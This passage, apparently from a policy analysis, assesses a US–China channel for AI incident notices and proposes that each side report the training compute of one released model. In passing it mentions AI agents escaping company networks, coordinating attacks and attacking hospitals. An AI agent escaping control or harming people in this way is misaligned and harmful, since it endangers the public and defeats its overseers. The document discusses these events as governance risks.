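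Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The staff would therefore need to be able to reach the president and Xi at any hour, as well as read computer logs.

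Sisson also counts deliberate attacks using AI as possible incidents. No government would announce an attack it had ordered, but it might warn its rival about an attack by criminals or terrorists. Warning the US would be harder for China if the attackers used a downloadable Chinese model, because a developer usually can't see what people do with its model on other computers, as it could if the model ran on its own servers.

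### The trap and the lead

Officials and experts in both countries doubt that the channel can achieve much. Bessent said on 20 November that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. He called Chinese models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based attacks, and said the best defence was for American companies to remain at the frontier. On that view, information that helps China catch up also makes Americans less safe. According to *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* in The Indian Express, Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails but feared that rules could put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

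McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. But he says talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

Chinese doubts start from the same facts. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, says the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). This fairly describes what Bessent has said in public. To Beijing, the chip rule looks like further evidence for the suspicion that stalled the talks in Switzerland, particularly because the Commerce Department said the rule was written at the direction of the National Security Council and Bessent's department, the Treasury.

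Supporters make modest claims. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Wu Xinbo of China's Fudan University wants officials on both sides to communicate more and carry out what the presidents have already agreed.

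The objections to an agreement that limits AI or reveals how to build it are strong, but they are much weaker against a warning that an agent has escaped. Such a warning doesn't stop China from building anything, and it needn't reveal how an American model works. The supporters have the better argument about incident notices, but there is little evidence so far for their hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones.

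### Whether it makes AI safer and who gains

The channel passes the safety test, though its effect will probably be small. A short notice that an agent has escaped reveals little about how far ahead its owner is, so it gives close rivals no new reason to skimp on safety. The notice also lets the other government protect its computers and makes that government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

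Notices of serious accidents could also make both governments more cautious, which is consistent with recent events. In Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as academic, but in 2026 alarm about Mythos in both capitals helped restart the talks. One episode can't show that alarming news generally produces restraint, and neither government has slowed its AI development by agreement.

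Both states should benefit from the channel. The public incidents of 2026 mostly involved American companies, so China would probably receive more warnings than it sent. The United States could quickly explain an accident before China retaliated. If Bessent is right that attacks come from Chinese models, it could also use the channel to complain about them, although the Chinese developers might know little about who was using their models.

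Whether the states would report truthfully depends on where the harm occurs. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by admitting an accident and 4 units if it is caught hiding one. It should report if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 25%. An attack on a foreign hospital leaves evidence on the victim's computers, so the chance of being caught is fairly high. An AI agent that escapes inside a company's own network may leave nothing for foreigners to find. The channel therefore passes the compliance test for harm that crosses the border, but probably fails it for accidents at home unless a company or a journalist makes them public.

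### What the channel reveals, costs and leaves unchecked

A short notice without technical detail would reveal little, but a full report on the Hugging Face attack could show a rival how hundreds of agents worked together. The channel passes this test if the governments agree on a short form and don't demand the full logs.

Bessent's exchange of testing practices is riskier because, as Bucknall and colleagues warned, testing techniques can also help a rival improve its models. The two sides could safely compare when they test a model, who does it and which dangers they look for. They should keep their test questions and their techniques for drawing out hidden abilities secret. They haven't yet said what they would share and what they would withhold.

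The agreement includes no compensation for incident notices, and none seems necessary, since each side benefits from being warned. Complaints will probably be about how many notices each side sends. If American companies keep causing or disclosing most of the incidents, the United States might send eight notices for every two it receives and conclude that China is hiding some. That conclusion might be wrong, because some Chinese developers can't see how people use their models and may not know about some incidents.

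For compute, the lack of compensation would be a serious problem. Under the new rule, the United States restricts rented chips, one of the safer rewards it could have offered, without asking for anything in return. But officials will review licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could still offer this reward later by granting licences to customers whose governments report what they are doing.

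American officials may already weigh chip restrictions against diplomacy. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions on a chip customer suspected of smuggling in order to avoid a "blow up" with China. An official bargain over licences would at least make such choices predictable. But members of Congress who want tougher controls would probably object to trading chips for reports.

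The two governments have not agreed on any way to check the notices. A state that suffers the harm can confirm part of a notice from its own records, but it can't easily tell whether the other side has reported every incident or described the cause correctly. Neither government could therefore rely on the channel to detect a breakout, but it is good enough for warnings, because a state that receives a false alarm loses little by checking its computers.

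### Whether the channel will last

The channel survived its first test. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still gave Trump a rare airport welcome and promised more cooperation on AI. According to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's leaders want to stay on good terms with Trump so that he will help stop further export controls, a motive that has little to do with AI.

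That reason could disappear. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and Trump has two years left in office. Xi warned him in Shenzhen to do the "right thing" on Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). China has broken off talks and military contacts over Taiwan before, once for about 15 months. If there were two serious AI incidents a year, two or three would occur during a gap that long.

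Suspending the channel would also hurt China, which makes suspension less useful as leverage. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital while the channel was closed, China would lack the quickest way to get the attack stopped. But Chinese leaders accepted a similar risk when they refused military calls, so this risk may not keep them talking.

Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information in it. The governments could improve its chances by letting technical staff exchange notices without a decision from political leaders each time, and by agreeing to keep the line open when the broader AI dialogue stops. For now, durability is the test that calls for the most cautious verdict. The channel will probably survive an ordinary trade dispute, but there is no good reason yet to count on it in a crisis over Taiwan.

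### A first notice of a training run

Neither government is ready to announce its training runs in advance. If they did, the United States would reveal when a stronger model was coming, and China would have to explain how it obtained the chips for a large run. A smaller step would be for each government to report one completed training run.

Each side would choose a leading model that one of its companies has already released. It would tell the other side when training ended, roughly how much compute the training used (including post-training) and how it calculated that figure. The figure could be as coarse as "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP". The notice wouldn't include the chips' location, type or owner.

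This would reveal very little. The United States wouldn't give away an unreleased advance, because anyone can already use the model. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which is about a twentieth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A Chinese notice of such a run would reveal little about the total number of chips or how they arrived.

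Each government would give the same kind of information, so neither would need compensation. The receiver could compare the notice with the model's abilities and with published estimates, which might expose a figure that was wrong by a factor of ten but not one that was wrong by a third. A modest lie would gain the sender little, because nobody would base a military decision on the notice. Withholding notices would put almost no pressure on the other government, so it would be of little use in a trade dispute.

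The main benefit of the notice would be to get the two governments to count training compute in the same way, which matters especially now that post-training takes up so much of it. They would need that method for any later agreement. They would also find out how long it takes to get the figures from a company. The notice would not warn anyone of a breakout.

Some things would have to change first:

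- The incident channel would need a written threshold, staff on both sides and an agreed time for replies.
- The governments would have to agree which systems and which stages of training the notice covers.
- At least one company in each country would have to supply the figures. A single trial could rely on volunteers, but regular notices would require reporting duties that neither country has at the national level.
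- The United States would have to promise not to use the notices to enforce its chip controls. China would have reason to doubt this, so the figures should stay too coarse to be much use for that purpose.
- Trump would have to accept that reporting a finished, released model doesn't mean opening up the American lead.

If several rounds went well, the governments could report every new model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP within a month of its release. Advance notice of training runs would be a much bigger step, because the leader would give up more than the follower. In return, China could declare its compute in broad ranges, and the United States could license some rented chips for Chinese companies whose training runs the notices covered. The United States would have to relax a rule it has just introduced, and China would have to reveal more about its hardware than it ever has about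 its nuclear weapons.
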